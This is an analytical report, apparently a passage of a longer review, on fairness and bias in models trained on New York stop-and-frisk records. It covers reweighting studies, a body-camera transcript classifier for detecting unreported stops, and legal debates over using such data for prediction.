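| Group A, elsewhere | 200 | 10 | 1.35 | 270 | 13.5 |
| Group B, heavily policed precinct | 400 | 44 | 0.625 | 250 | 27.5 |
| Group B, elsewhere | 100 | 6 | 2.5 | 250 | 15 |

The weighted rate is 6.5 percent for group A (19.5 out of 300) and 8.5 percent for group B (42.5 out of 500). To make the model fair for the city, the analyst sets the group thresholds again, this time to equalize the weighted rates.

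To calculate the weights, the analyst needs separate data on the city's population, because the stop records leave out people whom police did not stop. The weights that Ren and colleagues used would not work here, because they balance only groups of people whom police had stopped.

### Results for New York

Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on stops for suspected weapon possession. The model estimates the chance that a search would find no weapon, using the precinct, sex, type of location and 30 indicators of the reasons for suspicion. Goel and colleagues had proposed a second check on people an officer already wanted to stop. Kallus and Zhou imagined a model that would choose whom to stop and search, so they took the whole city as the target population. They weighted the stops to match the number of residents of each race in each precinct, according to the 2010 American Community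 Survey.

They then adjusted the model for equal opportunity and, separately, for equalized odds. The table gives the share of innocent people each version would flag.

| Group | Equal opportunity, people stopped | Equal opportunity, city | Equalized odds, people stopped | Equalized odds, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
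| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

After the adjustment for equal opportunity, the model would flag innocent white Hispanic people almost twice as often as innocent white people. Equalized odds reduced the differences but did not remove them. That version missed 20 percent of armed people in every group among those stopped, but across the city it would miss 22 percent of armed white people and only 12 percent of armed white Hispanic people.

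In both invented examples, error rates were lower in the city than among people stopped. In the New York data, they were higher in the city for every group except white people under equal opportunity. Goel and colleagues found that stops in the most heavily policed neighborhoods rarely turned up a weapon, so the model would rate people there as low risks. Reweighting may have raised the error rates because it gives more influence to people in precincts with fewer stops and higher hit rates, whom the model would rate as higher risks. The stops of white people may have come more often from such precincts already, which would explain why their rate hardly changed.

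### How far the weights represent the city

Kallus and Zhou use weights to correct for precinct and race. Within each precinct and racial group, they assume that the people stopped are typical of residents in every other recorded respect. This cannot be true of sex, because more than 90 percent of the people police stopped were male, which makes the reweighted "city" about 90 percent male too. It is also untrue of the reasons for suspicion, because most residents are not making furtive movements or carrying a suspicious object at any given moment. Taken literally, the lowest rate in the table would mean flagging about 900,000 innocent people in a city of over eight million.

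The figures show what happens to a supposedly fair model when an analyst changes only the mix of precincts within each racial group. Even this limited change undid the adjustment. The figures don't predict what the model would do on the street, where the true differences between groups could be larger or smaller. The weights don't account for how officers choose people within a precinct, and including that might change one group's rate much more than another's.

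Like any benchmark based on residents, the weights also ignore commuters and visitors. Kallus and Zhou capped the weights at 10 so that a few stops in rarely policed precincts could not dominate the results. The cap makes the estimates more stable, but it gives those precincts too little influence.

Kallus and Zhou also assume that people with the same recorded features and race are equally likely to have a weapon whether or not police stopped them. They consider this reasonable because officers do not know in advance who is armed. But the assumption fails if officers act on signs of a weapon that the form leaves out, because the people they let pass would be less likely to be armed than the people they stopped with the same recorded features and race.

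This failure would make the error rates for innocent people only slightly less reliable. Nearly everyone is unarmed, so those rates depend almost entirely on whom the model flags, and the model uses only the recorded features. The rates for armed people are much less reliable because they depend on where to find the armed people police never stopped, and the records lack that information.

Kallus and Zhou report no margins of error for the New York rates and do not test how much the rates change under different assumptions. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) provides a framework for such tests when a conclusion depends on several assumptions at once, and applies it to racial disparities in the use of force. A similar analysis of residual unfairness could start with weights that correct for sex, which the census records for every precinct.

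### Why residual unfairness is compatible with bias reversal

Kallus and Zhou call their result "bias in, bias out", a phrase that Rambachan and Roth challenge. Both papers train a logistic regression on the New York records, using a label that depends on police choices. Kallus and Zhou find that prejudiced policing can harm a group even after a fairness adjustment, while Rambachan and Roth find that it can make a model more lenient toward that group. These results do not conflict, because the papers make different assumptions about officers and compare different things.

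| | Rambachan and Roth | Kallus and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| What officers act on | Recorded features, race and cues missing from the data | Recorded features and race |
| What bias does to the model's risk estimates | Lowers them for the group police target | Nothing |
| Fairness adjustment | None | Equal error rates among people stopped |
| What the paper compares | Models trained on more and less biased officers' decisions | Different groups' error rates under one model |

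Bias reversal can happen only if officers act on information missing from the data. If they use only recorded information, people with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk whether or not police stop them, so the model learns the correct risk however biased the officers are. Bias still affects which innocent people enter the data, which distorts the error rates an analyst uses to set the thresholds.

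The comparisons also differ, so one model can show both bias reversal and unfairness between groups. Suppose a model flags 12 percent of innocent black people and 8 percent of innocent white people in the city, but would have flagged 15 percent of the innocent black people if less biased officers had supplied the data. The bias reversal is the drop from 15 to 12 percent, and the unfairness is the gap between 12 and 8 percent.

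Real officers use both recorded and unrecorded information, so both effects can occur in the same model. Setting a separate threshold for each group may then cancel the leniency that comes from bias reversal. Suppose biased searches lower the model's risk estimate for every black person by 3 percentage points. To flag the same share of innocent black people in the training data as before, the analyst has to lower the threshold for black people by 3 points too, and the model then flags the same people. The adjustment would remove the leniency but not any distortion caused by where police stopped people and on what recorded grounds.

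## Training models to check police conduct

The models described so far estimate something about members of the public, and their worst problems arise because police decide whom to stop and what to write down. Researchers can instead model those decisions. Ridgeway's comparison of officers with their colleagues had a similar aim. More recently, researchers have compared officers' decisions with an estimate of risk, or searched body-camera footage for stops that officers did not report.

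### Comparing frisks at equal risk

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assessed officers' frisk decisions with a model that estimates how likely a frisk is to find a weapon. They trained it on 622,826 stops from 2009 and 2010 in which officers had frisked someone. They then applied it to about 1.1 million stops from 2011 and 2012, including those without a frisk. At every level of estimated risk, officers frisked black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people.

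This method, *risk-adjusted regression*, leaves out other factors that might explain a disparity, because adjusting for them can hide it. Suppose everyone officers stop is equally likely to have a weapon, but the officers frisk 70 percent of the people they stop in public housing and 40 percent of those they stop elsewhere, whatever their race.

| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped in public housing | 800 | 200 |
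| Stopped elsewhere | 200 | 800 |
| Frisked | 640 (64%) | 460 (46%) |

An analyst who adjusts for location will find no disparity, while one who adjusts only for risk will find a gap of 18 percentage points. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues treat that gap as *disparate impact*, a concept from employment law. An employer whose hiring practice disproportionately excludes people of one race has to justify it, and can still lose if another practice would serve the same purpose with less disparity. For New York, the alternative could be a stopping rule like the one Goel and colleagues proposed, because making only the riskier half of the stops would have recovered an estimated 90 percent or so of the weapons. Disparate impact does not require intent, so this evidence alone would not establish the kind of violation Scheindlin found.

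The gap remained when the researchers also adjusted for location, which could justify some of it. On the subway, where a weapon could do more harm, an officer might reasonably frisk people who are less likely to have one. Selective labels are a harder problem. The model learned only from people whom officers frisked, so it may overestimate how likely other people were to have a weapon. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think this could explain gaps this large only if officers had a great deal of information that they didn't record. They have published their data and code, so other researchers can test that judgment.

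A check on one police tactic can also miss the tactic that replaces it. In 2015, Chicago police agreed to reform their pedestrian stops, and the number reported fell from roughly 600,000 that year to 100,000 the next. Traffic stops rose from about 100,000 in 2015 to nearly 600,000 in 2019. In New York, a check that relies on stop forms will miss the stops that officers labeled Level 2.

### Recognizing a stop from the words spoken

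Rob Voigt, Nicholas Camp, Dan Sutton and Jennifer Eberhardt, a team affiliated with Stanford University, looked for such stops in body-camera footage. They trained models to detect from a transcript whether officers had detained someone. In April 2026, Denerstein (2026) submitted the team's report to the court in *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices*.

The transcripts came from two sets of recordings reviewed by experts, whose decisions served as the labels. One set contained 1,702 encounters from March to May 2022, which retired judges had assessed for the CUNY study, Doherty and Chen's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025). The other contained 1,156 encounters from 2022 to 2024 that officers had classified as Level 2 and the monitor's team had audited. Software from Axon, which supplies the department's video platform, transcribed the recordings, and professional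 transcribers corrected 341 of the transcripts.

The best model overall was a *linear support vector machine*. It gives a weight to each of 5,000 common words and short phrases, adds up the weights of those that appear in a transcript, and classifies the encounter by whether the total passes a cutoff. The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every transcript was tested once. They discarded cases at random until each task had equal numbers of both classes, so guessing would be right half the time.

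| Task | Recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate correctly documented stops from lower-level encounters | CUNY | 91.0% |
| Find unreported stops among encounters labeled Level 2 | Monitor | 72.9% |
| Separate all stops from all lower-level encounters | Both | 81.7% |
| Separate unlawful stops from lawful ones | CUNY | 71.6% |

The 91.0 percent figure covers the easy cases, in which the officer's label was right. An auditor needs the model for the encounters in the second row, which officers described as something less than a stop.

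The 81.7 percent accuracy is also only about four points higher than the 78 percent or so that a program would get by calling every CUNY encounter a stop and every monitor encounter a non-stop. Three quarters of the CUNY encounters were stops, compared with about a fifth of the monitor's. The model may have gained some of its accuracy by picking up differences between the two sets.

The weights show which words the model relied on. In documented stops, people often said "the reason" and "free to go". Unreported stops more often contained vague requests such as "you don't mind" and protests such as "nothing on me". The researchers also adapted two small language models, DistilBERT and ModernBERT, to the task, but these did no better than the word weights. The researchers did not test the much larger models now available, so their results are a poor guide to what current AI could achieve.

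### Choosing which videos people should review

A model with 73 percent accuracy on balanced data would produce many false alarms in practice. The CUNY judges found unreported stops in about 3 percent of low-level encounters, or 30 in every 1,000. If the model is right about 73 percent of stops and 73 percent of other encounters, it would correctly flag about 22 of those 30 stops and wrongly flag about 262 other encounters. It is more useful for ranking videos, so that reviewers can start with the most suspicious ones.

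Voigt and colleagues tested this on the monitor's audit sample, scoring each video with a model that had not seen it in training.

| Videos reviewed | Unreported stops found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,156 | 216 | 18.7% |
| 300 chosen at random | about 56 | 18.7% |
| 300 with the highest scores | 109 | 36.3% |

Reviewers who watched the top quarter of the videos would have found 109 of the unreported stops, just over half. The researchers describe this as a quarter of the effort, but the full audit found about twice as many stops. Reviewers would need to watch about 580 randomly chosen videos to find 109 stops, so the ranking roughly halves the work.

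To decide how far down the list to go, a reviewer also needs the scores to be calibrated, meaning that the percentages themselves are right. The researchers adjusted the scores to achieve this and found them only slightly overconfident. But calibration depends on how common stops are in the data, and about half of the combined training data were stops. For a set of videos with a different share, the analyst has to correct the odds:

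corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of a stop in the new videos ÷ odds of a stop in the training data)

A score of 60 percent means odds of 1.5 to 1. If stops sound the same everywhere, a video with that score has about a 26 percent chance of showing a stop among the monitor's Level 2 videos, where 18.7 percent were stops. The chance is about 4 percent in a set where only 3 percent are stops. The correction doesn't change the ranking, but a supervisor who took the raw score literally would badly misjudge most of the videos.

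The report's boldest projection contains a similar mistake. The 7 highest-scoring videos in the sample were all unreported stops, and Voigt and colleagues inferred that reviewers could check the top 3 percent of the city's low-level recordings, or 5,490 a month, with a hit rate near 100 percent. But those 7 videos were 3 percent of the sample's 216 unreported stops and only 0.6 percent of its 1,156 videos. If 3 percent of low-level recordings contain a stop, the model would also have to find practically all of them to reach that hit rate. In a later essay for Vital City, the researchers made a more modest claim about the top 1 percent.

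They also recommend continuing random audits. The videos a model picks cannot directly show how common unreported stops are, because it picks them for being suspicious. Random audits also catch stops that are hard to detect from what is said, as when several officers silently surround someone. Without these audits, reviewers would never see the videos that the model wrongly ranks low, and retraining on the reviewed videos would not correct the error. Random reviews of videos are lawful, unlike random stops, so errors in this kind of model are much easier to find and correct than errors in a weapon model.

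### Higher scores for encounters with black and Hispanic people

Voigt and colleagues also found that, among encounters below the level of a stop, the models gave higher scores to those with black and Hispanic people than to those with white and other people. The table gives the difference in percentage points, adjusted for sex, borough, local crime and, for the first model, several other circumstances.

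| Model | Hispanic people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Documented stops | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Unreported stops | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| All stops | 9.0 | 10.3 |

The models may have merely learned to associate black people's speech with stops, which made up 57 percent of the encounters with black people in the data and 30 percent of those with white and other people. The researchers therefore trained a model only on encounters with black people, so that it could not learn this shortcut. It still scored low-level encounters with black and Hispanic people about 7 points higher.

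The finding is consistent with officers speaking to black and Hispanic people more as if detaining them. But the scores reflect everything said in the encounter, not just the officer's words. The transcription software was so bad at telling speakers apart that the researchers called this part of its output "largely unusable". If black people expect to be searched and say "I ain't got nothing" sooner, the score will rise even if the officer behaves the same way. Training only on encounters with black people does not rule this out.

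Experts had watched the recordings of these encounters and decided that they were not stops, so the gap also does not show that they were. In terms of the fairness rules discussed earlier, the gap suggests more false alarms for black and Hispanic people. A false alarm here only leads someone to review a video, which is a far smaller burden than a search. Missed stops matter more, because they could distort an audit. Some stops of white people sounded like ordinary conversations, so the model may miss a larger share of white people's stops. An auditor who relied on the model alone could then overstate the racial disparity in unreported stops. The study does not report missed stops or false alarms by race at any particular cutoff, and a department should measure both before using the model.

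The largest racial gaps were in the scores for unlawfulness. Among unreported stops, the adjusted scores were 22 points higher for black people and 17 points higher for Hispanic people. Among reported stops, the adjusted gaps were small and could be due to chance. If the scores are accurate, the stops least likely to be reviewed also have the largest racial disparity. However, the researchers trained the model to recognize unlawful stops from the CUNY judges' decisions, then applied it to the monitor's recordings, for which they had no such decisions to check it against.

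### Who chose the recordings and the labels

This model has a great advantage over one trained on stop forms, because outside experts, rather than the officer whose conduct is in question, supplied the labels after watching what happened. The samples also included encounters that officers had not reported as stops, so the researchers could learn from some of the cases missing from the public files.

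Officers still influenced the sample, because an encounter that nobody filmed has no transcript for a language model to analyze. If an officer turned the camera on late, the words that began the stop may be missing. *Monitor's Thirtieth Report* (NYPD Monitor, 2026) tracks whether officers film their stops. The data are also limited for Level 1, the label on most low-level videos. The monitor's recordings were all Level 2, and the CUNY study began with 622 low-level encounters, only about 19 of which included an unreported stop.

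The labels are expert opinions about hard legal questions. About 8 percent of the low-level encounters needed a third judge because the first two disagreed. Whether a stop was lawful depends on what the officer knew beforehand, while the transcript mostly contains what people said afterward. The model therefore has to rely on indirect signs, such as someone complaining of being stopped "for no reason".

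The transcription software got about 31 words wrong for every 100 spoken, which adds noise to all of these results. The model for all stops was right 87.6 percent of the time on corrected transcripts and 81.2 percent on uncorrected ones, which the researchers take as a sign that better transcription would help. It probably would, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit because the corrected transcripts all came from the CUNY set, where stops were easier to recognize. The study doesn't report transcription errors by race, so readers can't tell whether worse transcripts for one group affected the racial comparisons.

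### Counting the words officers use to request a search

Some checks don't need a trained classifier. The department's guide suggests that an officer seeking consent to a search say that the search requires consent, ask whether the person understands, and then ask permission. Voigt and colleagues searched the transcripts of 1,770 stops from 2023 in which officers had reported asking for consent.

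Someone said "consent" in 12.7 percent of these stops and "search" in 46.0 percent. Only 3.2 percent included all the key terms of the suggested wording. Even with a generous allowance for words missed in transcription, at least 75 percent of the stops lacked "consent" and at least 40 percent lacked "search".

Officers often used vaguer language. They asked to "check" in 36.7 percent of the stops and used a form of "do you mind" in 16.8 percent. A person who answers "no" to "do you mind if I search you?" may be agreeing or refusing. Officers used "do you mind" in 20.6 percent of the stops of black people and 15.3 percent of the others. In the few stops where someone used a phrase such as "don't consent", officers recorded consent about half the time. Some of those people may have changed their minds, so a reviewer would have to watch the videos to know how many records were false.

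### Use by police and outside groups

The NYPD does not appear to have responded publicly to the Stanford study or adopted its models. The department's February policy, *Body Worn Cameras* (2026), omits an earlier draft's statement that the cameras do not use AI. The department said it removed the statement because the term "AI" has no standard definition, so the change is not evidence that it adopted the models.

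Voigt and colleagues suggest using the scores in ComplianceStat, meetings begun in January 2024 at which police leaders question commanders about their units' stops. Staff already review videos before these meetings and could use the scores to choose which ones to watch. Chohlas-Wood (2026), a former director of analytics at the NYPD, makes a broader case for using AI in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*. He argues that reforms require overworked staff to examine more information, and that hiring enough people to do so would cost too much.

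Finding more violations will achieve little if the department does not act on them. Its own auditors identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches in 2024. Eight incidents led to a penalty from a supervisor, and another 110 led to a negative comment on an officer's record. In February 2025, Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch acknowledged in a memo that the department had failed to discipline repeated violations properly.

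Nashville police cut traffic stops by nearly 80 percent between 2017 and 2019 without a rise in crime. They did so after residents campaigned against the stops and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that the stops had little effect on crime. The Stanford team has analyzed more than 1.3 million videos from two California cities and found that, after a training course, officers were more likely to tell drivers why they had stopped them.

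Newer systems analyze the video as well as the words. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes one built with the police in Rochester, New York. It processes video and audio together in 30-second pieces and rechecks a piece before citing it in an answer. Analyzing the video could help with stops in which officers say little while detaining someone, but such models still make basic mistakes. *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (Princeton Engineering, 2026) reports that models failed in one of four cases to identify details such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

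Outside groups can also run these checks if they get the footage. HRDAG's *How Processing Body-Worn Camera Footage Led to Reform on Traffic Stops* describes work with the American Civil Liberties Union on stops by sheriff's deputies. A partial settlement in December 2025 restricted those stops. Students are now building classifiers to check, among other things, whether deputies turn their cameras on at the start and explain the stop. In New York, access was a problem even for researchers with a court's approval. The Stanford team and the department could not agree on data security, so transcribers had to work inside Axon's software, and many quit.

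## Deciding whether stop records should be used for prediction

When a model that helps police choose whom to stop makes a mistake, it can lead officers to detain and search an innocent person. Such a model therefore needs a much stronger justification than one that picks videos for review, and accurate predictions alone are not enough to justify it.

### A written rule compared with officers' judgment

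Goel and colleagues argue in their 2017 law review article that a statistical rule could cut needless stops and make the standard for a stop open to inspection. Courts now let almost any sign count toward suspicion. Justice Thurgood Marshall complained in a 1989 dissent that drug agents had found it suspicious both to leave a plane first and to leave it last, to buy a one-way ticket and a round trip, and to act nervously and too calmly. This lets an officer justify nearly any stop afterward. A rule that fixes the weight of each sign in advance removes some of this freedom, and outsiders can check the weights against results.

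They compare the model with officers' present judgment and conclude that the model is better at predicting which weapon stops will succeed. The comparison is fair in one respect, because a flawed rule can still improve on more flawed decisions. Anyone who rejects the rule therefore has to consider what officers do without it.

But the city has other options. After the Floyd ruling, officers made far fewer weapon stops and found weapons in a larger share of them, without using a model. Commanders can also tell officers to give up a category of stops that rarely succeeds. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues concluded that stops in New York had not met their public-safety goals, so ending most of them is also a serious alternative. A proposed model should have to do better than these options, because it is too easy to do better than officers did in 2012.

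Goel and colleagues favor looser uses than automated stops, such as guidelines that officers could depart from. These would provide much of the benefit without scoring people on the street.

### Data from unlawful policing

Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, object to the records themselves. They call records "dirty data" if corrupt, biased or unlawful police work produced or shaped them. They examined 13 US jurisdictions, including New York, where the development or use of predictive software overlapped with official findings or settlements about police misconduct. In nine of the 13, data from the period of misconduct were available to the software.

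Their objection also applies to crime reports. More than a hundred retired NYPD captains and higher-ranking officers said in a survey that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. Police misconduct can therefore also distort a forecast that uses only reported crime.

P. Jeffrey Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, has argued that analysts should try to find and correct the biases in police data before rejecting the data. Richardson and colleagues doubt that this can work. Departments have little incentive to identify their own bad records, nobody has a method for spotting bad practices as they happen, and no correction can restore crimes that police never recorded. New York's stop files have no column marking the unlawful stops. Even if an analyst could delete every unlawful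 stop, the remaining rows would still describe people whom officers chose under a discriminatory policy.

The article documents that systems were exposed to bad data, but it doesn't measure how far any system's predictions were wrong. For stop records, the direction of the error isn't obvious, because searches on weak grounds can lower a model's estimate of risk for the group that police target. The evidence is enough to put the burden of proof on a department that wants to use such records, though it doesn't show that every resulting model would be harsher on black people.

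A moral objection would remain even if the predictions were accurate, because the city would be benefiting from its own violations. American law limits such benefits in other settings. Courts often exclude evidence that police obtained through an unlawful search, and in 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Richardson and colleagues found that none of the legal agreements they reviewed restricted the later use of data from the unlawful period, and they want future agreements to do so. A sensible restriction would exempt lawsuits and audits, where the records are evidence against the institution that broke the law.

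### The authority of a score

Critics also fear that numerical predictions will make a discredited practice look scientific. Some critics call this "tech-washing", according to *Predictive Policing Explained* (2020) by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that sued the NYPD for records. A critic quoted in The Daily Beast's *‘Red Flags’ as New Documents Point to Blind Spots* said the NYPD's crime forecasts were "digitizing the legacy of stop-and-frisk".

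Evidence from Chicago suggests that police can use a score in ways its designers did not advertise. From 2012 the city's police kept a Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Its official purpose was to direct people to social services. According to Richardson and colleagues, police made 558 notifications to people on the list in 2016, and 26 people attended a meeting. A RAND evaluation found that most officers received no guidance on using the list. People on the list were 50 percent more likely than similar people to have a contact card, the form officers filled in after a street stop. The evaluation found no reduction in gun violence, and the city shelved the program in January 2020.

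A score can also limit officers' authority to stop people. Goel and colleagues' checklist gave "furtive movements" no points, so an officer who followed it could not rely on them. If a low score can block a stop but a high score can never justify one, the model only restrains officers. Chicago's list had no such limit, and officers treated being on it as a reason to contact someone.

### Harm to people who carry nothing

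In Terry v. Ohio the Supreme Court called a stop and frisk "a serious intrusion upon the sanctity of the person". An unarmed man subjected to one gains nothing from learning that officers found guns on a fifth of the other people they stopped. Even under Goel and colleagues' stopping rule, finding 90 percent of the weapons would have taken roughly 159,000 stops that found no weapon over two years.

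Defenders can reply that officers actually made far more stops than this. That reply works for a rule that only filters existing stops, but a threshold sets a minimum risk for each stop without limiting how many stops police make. Suppose cameras picked out 400,000 people a year, each with a 5 percent risk of carrying a weapon. Police could stop all of them without breaking a 5 percent rule, and 380,000 would be unarmed.

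The harm is also unevenly spread. Goel and colleagues observe that people in minority neighborhoods feel the cumulative effect of stops, and they argue that courts should count a program's racial impact against it even when nobody intended that impact. An average over all stops does not show the burden on a teenager whom police stop every month.

Better targeting might not reduce crime, as the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007). Suppose 100 people in group A and 50 in group B carry weapons while police watch both groups equally. Police then shift their attention to A because searches there succeed more often. If A's members barely react, 95 still carry weapons. If B's members notice that police are watching them less, the number there may rise to 65. The total then rises from 150 to 160, although police followed an accurate prediction. Whether this would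 happen in New York depends on how each group responds to searches, which the stop records don't show.

### Consent

The people in the stop records did not agree to be included, and by definition they were not free to leave the encounter. Fabris and colleagues treat consent as one of five main issues in curating data for fairness research, along with anonymization, inclusivity, the labeling of sensitive attributes, and transparency.

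A strict consent rule would go too far, since it would end most outside scrutiny of the police. The reasons outsiders obtained the files suggest a better test. New York's attorney general obtained two years of stop records in 1999 after protests over a police killing, and in 2008 the New York Civil Liberties Union won a court order for the electronic database. Both wanted to examine the police. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that a use of personal information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. By that standard, using the records to measure discrimination is easy to defend, but using them to select the next people to stop is harder to defend because it would monitor the public with data obtained to examine the police.

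Since 2010, New York law has barred the NYPD from keeping in an electronic database the name or address of anyone who was stopped and released without further legal action. This makes it hard to build a list of risky individuals from these stops, but the police can still keep general characteristics such as race and sex. Someone who knows when and where a friend was stopped might still recognize the friend's record.

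### Whether a probability can supply individual suspicion

The Fourth Amendment requires grounds for suspecting a particular person, while a model estimates how often stops of similar people succeeded. Goel and colleagues see this conflict as smaller than it appears, because officers also reason from similar cases and the Supreme Court has described suspicion as a matter of probabilities. In Illinois v. Wardlow (2000), the Court relied on common sense about suspicious behavior partly because it lacked empirical studies, which statistical models could begin to provide.

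Whether stop records should be used for prediction depends heavily on the features the model uses. Suppose 6 percent of the young men on a certain subway platform at midnight carry a weapon. An officer who stops one of them on that basis knows nothing about what that man has done. If the officer has also seen a gun-shaped object in the man's jacket, an estimate of how often such objects turn out to be weapons can help a court judge the stop. The checklist shows why the two cases must stay separate. In areas where its threshold is zero, a person with no points would meet it. The officer's own observations must supply the individual suspicion, and the score can at most be used to test whether those observations are strong enough.

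Orin Kerr, a law professor, opposes putting a number on probable cause because he worries that judges would stop asking what the police left out. For example, a model might give a man with a metal tool a 20 percent chance of having an illegal weapon, and the officer might not mention that the man had just climbed out of a locksmith's van. Goel and colleagues answer that judges who review stops rarely ask such questions now. That is probably true, but it is a reason to make judges ask more of them, and a precise-looking percentage could lead judges to ask even fewer.

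There is also no agreed success rate that would justify a stop. Judge Frank Easterbrook thought a rate of about 28 percent respectable for airport searches of black women, given that perhaps 0.1 percent of such travelers were smuggling. Goel and colleagues infer that rates of 1 to 4 percent may be too low for street stops. The chance of finding a weapon also cannot show whether officers treated people differently by race. Among the Floyd plaintiffs, the model gives Cornelio McDonald a 4 percent chance of having had a weapon and Devin Almonor a 3 percent chance. Yet McDonald's was the only individual stop that Scheindlin found racially discriminatory, because officers had ignored people nearby who were not black and were behaving no differently.

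Goel and colleagues would prefer courts to judge a stop program as a whole. The Supreme Court does this with highway checkpoints, weighing the intrusion against the results. In 1979 it struck down random license checks because they added too little to road safety to justify stopping every driver. If courts judged street stops this way, estimates from stop records would be most useful for deciding whether the program should continue. However, courts still mostly examine ordinary street stops one at a time.

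### Whether a model may use race to correct for bias

The Supreme Court said in 1975 that border agents could treat Mexican appearance as one reason for suspicion, but not as sufficient reason by itself. A federal appeals court rejected its use even as one factor in 2000, reasoning that in areas with many Hispanic residents it applied to far too many innocent people. A model that uses race as a feature, such as the full weapon model, raises the same problem.

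Fairness corrections can make race decide who is stopped. In the earlier example of equal opportunity, the analyst set the threshold at 7 percent for white people and 3 percent for black people. If a white person and a black person each had an estimated risk of 5 percent, police would stop the black person but not the white person, solely because of race. The correction equalizes error rates by applying a different threshold to each group, which is the kind of double standard that researchers found in officers' behavior.

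When a US government body classifies people by race, courts apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In its 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions, the Supreme Court accepted remedying specific, identified violations as one such interest. New York could point to Scheindlin's findings, but it would have to explain why no race-neutral remedy would be enough. The checklist makes that difficult, because it leaves race out and still reduces black people's share of stops.

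A department is in a stronger legal position if it uses race to measure a model's errors and then chooses among rules that ignore race. Goel and colleagues also argue that if a department learns of a less discriminatory and more effective rule but keeps its existing practice, that is evidence of discrimination a court can consider. Precedent is largely against them, because the Supreme Court has held that knowing about unequal consequences is not the same as intending them.

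### Rules in the European Union and New York

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A program that scored passers-by by age, sex and neighborhood would be hard to reconcile with the ban, while one that provided a second check on an officer's documented observations might be allowed. The act classifies many other police risk assessments as "high-risk" and sets requirements for their data, records and human oversight. It also lets developers of high-risk systems process data on race, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

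New York City relies more on disclosure. The POST Act of 2020 requires the NYPD to publish policies on its surveillance technology, and a 2022 law requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. Chohlas-Wood (2026) points out in *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York* that the resulting inventory omits the department's license plate readers and its trial of Truleo, a program that analyzes body-camera footage. A stronger city law, from 2013, prohibits police from making race the deciding factor in whom they act against and lets people sue over policies with an unjustified racial impact. A model used to guide stops could have such an impact even if nobody intended it.

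None of these city laws requires proof that a tool works. The mayor praised subway weapon scanners before a month-long trial in which police found 12 knives and no guns, with 118 false alarms. Chohlas-Wood wants tools to be rigorously evaluated before they are permanently adopted. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* proposes that police also publish an impact statement before adopting a tool, much as builders must for projects that affect the environment.

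### Systems that police have actually used

No public document names a police force that has trained a deployed system on stop records to predict whom to stop. Atlas of Surveillance's *New York Police Department* lists stops among the data that police feed into predictive software but does not name a force that does this. The better-documented systems used other data or gave stops a smaller role.

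| System | Main data | Role of stop records |
|---|---|---|
| NYPD crime forecasts, from 2013 | Crime complaints, shootings, 911 calls about gunfire | None, according to the department |
| NYPD's Patternizr | Reports of burglaries, robberies and thefts | None known |
| Chicago's Strategic Subject List, 2012–2020 | Arrests, age, past victimization, gang affiliation | None among the published variables |
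| New Orleans' Palantir system, 2012–2018 | Police reports, service calls, city records | Included cards on street encounters |
| Los Angeles' LASER, ended 2019 | Criminal history, gang and parole status | Points for police contacts |

The NYPD tested products from three companies before it built its own forecasts, which help it decide where to send officers. The inputs cover the previous three years, according to a Brennan Center records request (2018). The department says it uses no arrests or other enforcement data, but it has refused to release the data sets. It argued in court, the Brennan Center reported, that criminals could use such information to predict where police would go. As of 2020 it did not save its predictions or log who had looked at them, so nobody outside the department could check its account.

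Patternizr finds past crimes that resemble a new one, to help analysts spot crimes by the same offender. Its developers, including Chohlas-Wood, called it fair. *A Bias-Free Predictive Policing Tool?* (2019) questions whether a tool that uses biased historical data can be fair. Chohlas-Wood notes that, as of March 2025, the New York Police Department had reported no permanent new AI system since Patternizr.

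The cases closest to a system trained on stops come from New Orleans and Los Angeles. Presentations by New Orleans officials list "field information cards", which record encounters even without an arrest, among the inputs to software that helped identify people at high risk of violence. The presentations do not show that the software learned its weights from those cards. In Los Angeles, according to Sarah Brayne's *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), police ranked individuals with a formula that added one point for each police contact. People chose the point values by hand, so the formula was not a trained model, but it created a feedback loop because each stop raised a person's score, which encouraged police to stop that person again.

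Systems that use crime reports avoid that loop but still depend on who calls the police and about what. Richardson and colleagues cite cases in which white residents called the police on black people who were having a barbecue or had failed to smile at a neighbor.

### The records as a research benchmark

Most computer scientists who use the stop files want to know whether a method works on real data, not to build a policing tool. The dispute is about whether they can learn that from these data.

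Researchers have learned the most from the stop records when their questions involved the policing itself. Kallus and Zhou needed real patterns of selection to see whether a fairness adjustment would hold beyond the people stopped, and Rambachan and Roth needed real searches to try out their theorems, so an ordinary loan dataset would not have served either paper as well.

Researchers learn much less when they treat the stop records as just another benchmark dataset with a race column. Suppose 100 people who were stopped had knives, but officers searched only 50 of them. The records will show 50 weapons. A model that flags all 100 people is right every time, but the benchmark counts 50 of those flags as false alarms, while a model that flags only the 50 people who were searched gets a perfect score. Researchers who compare the two by accuracy will choose the second model, which has learned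 whom officers tend to search.

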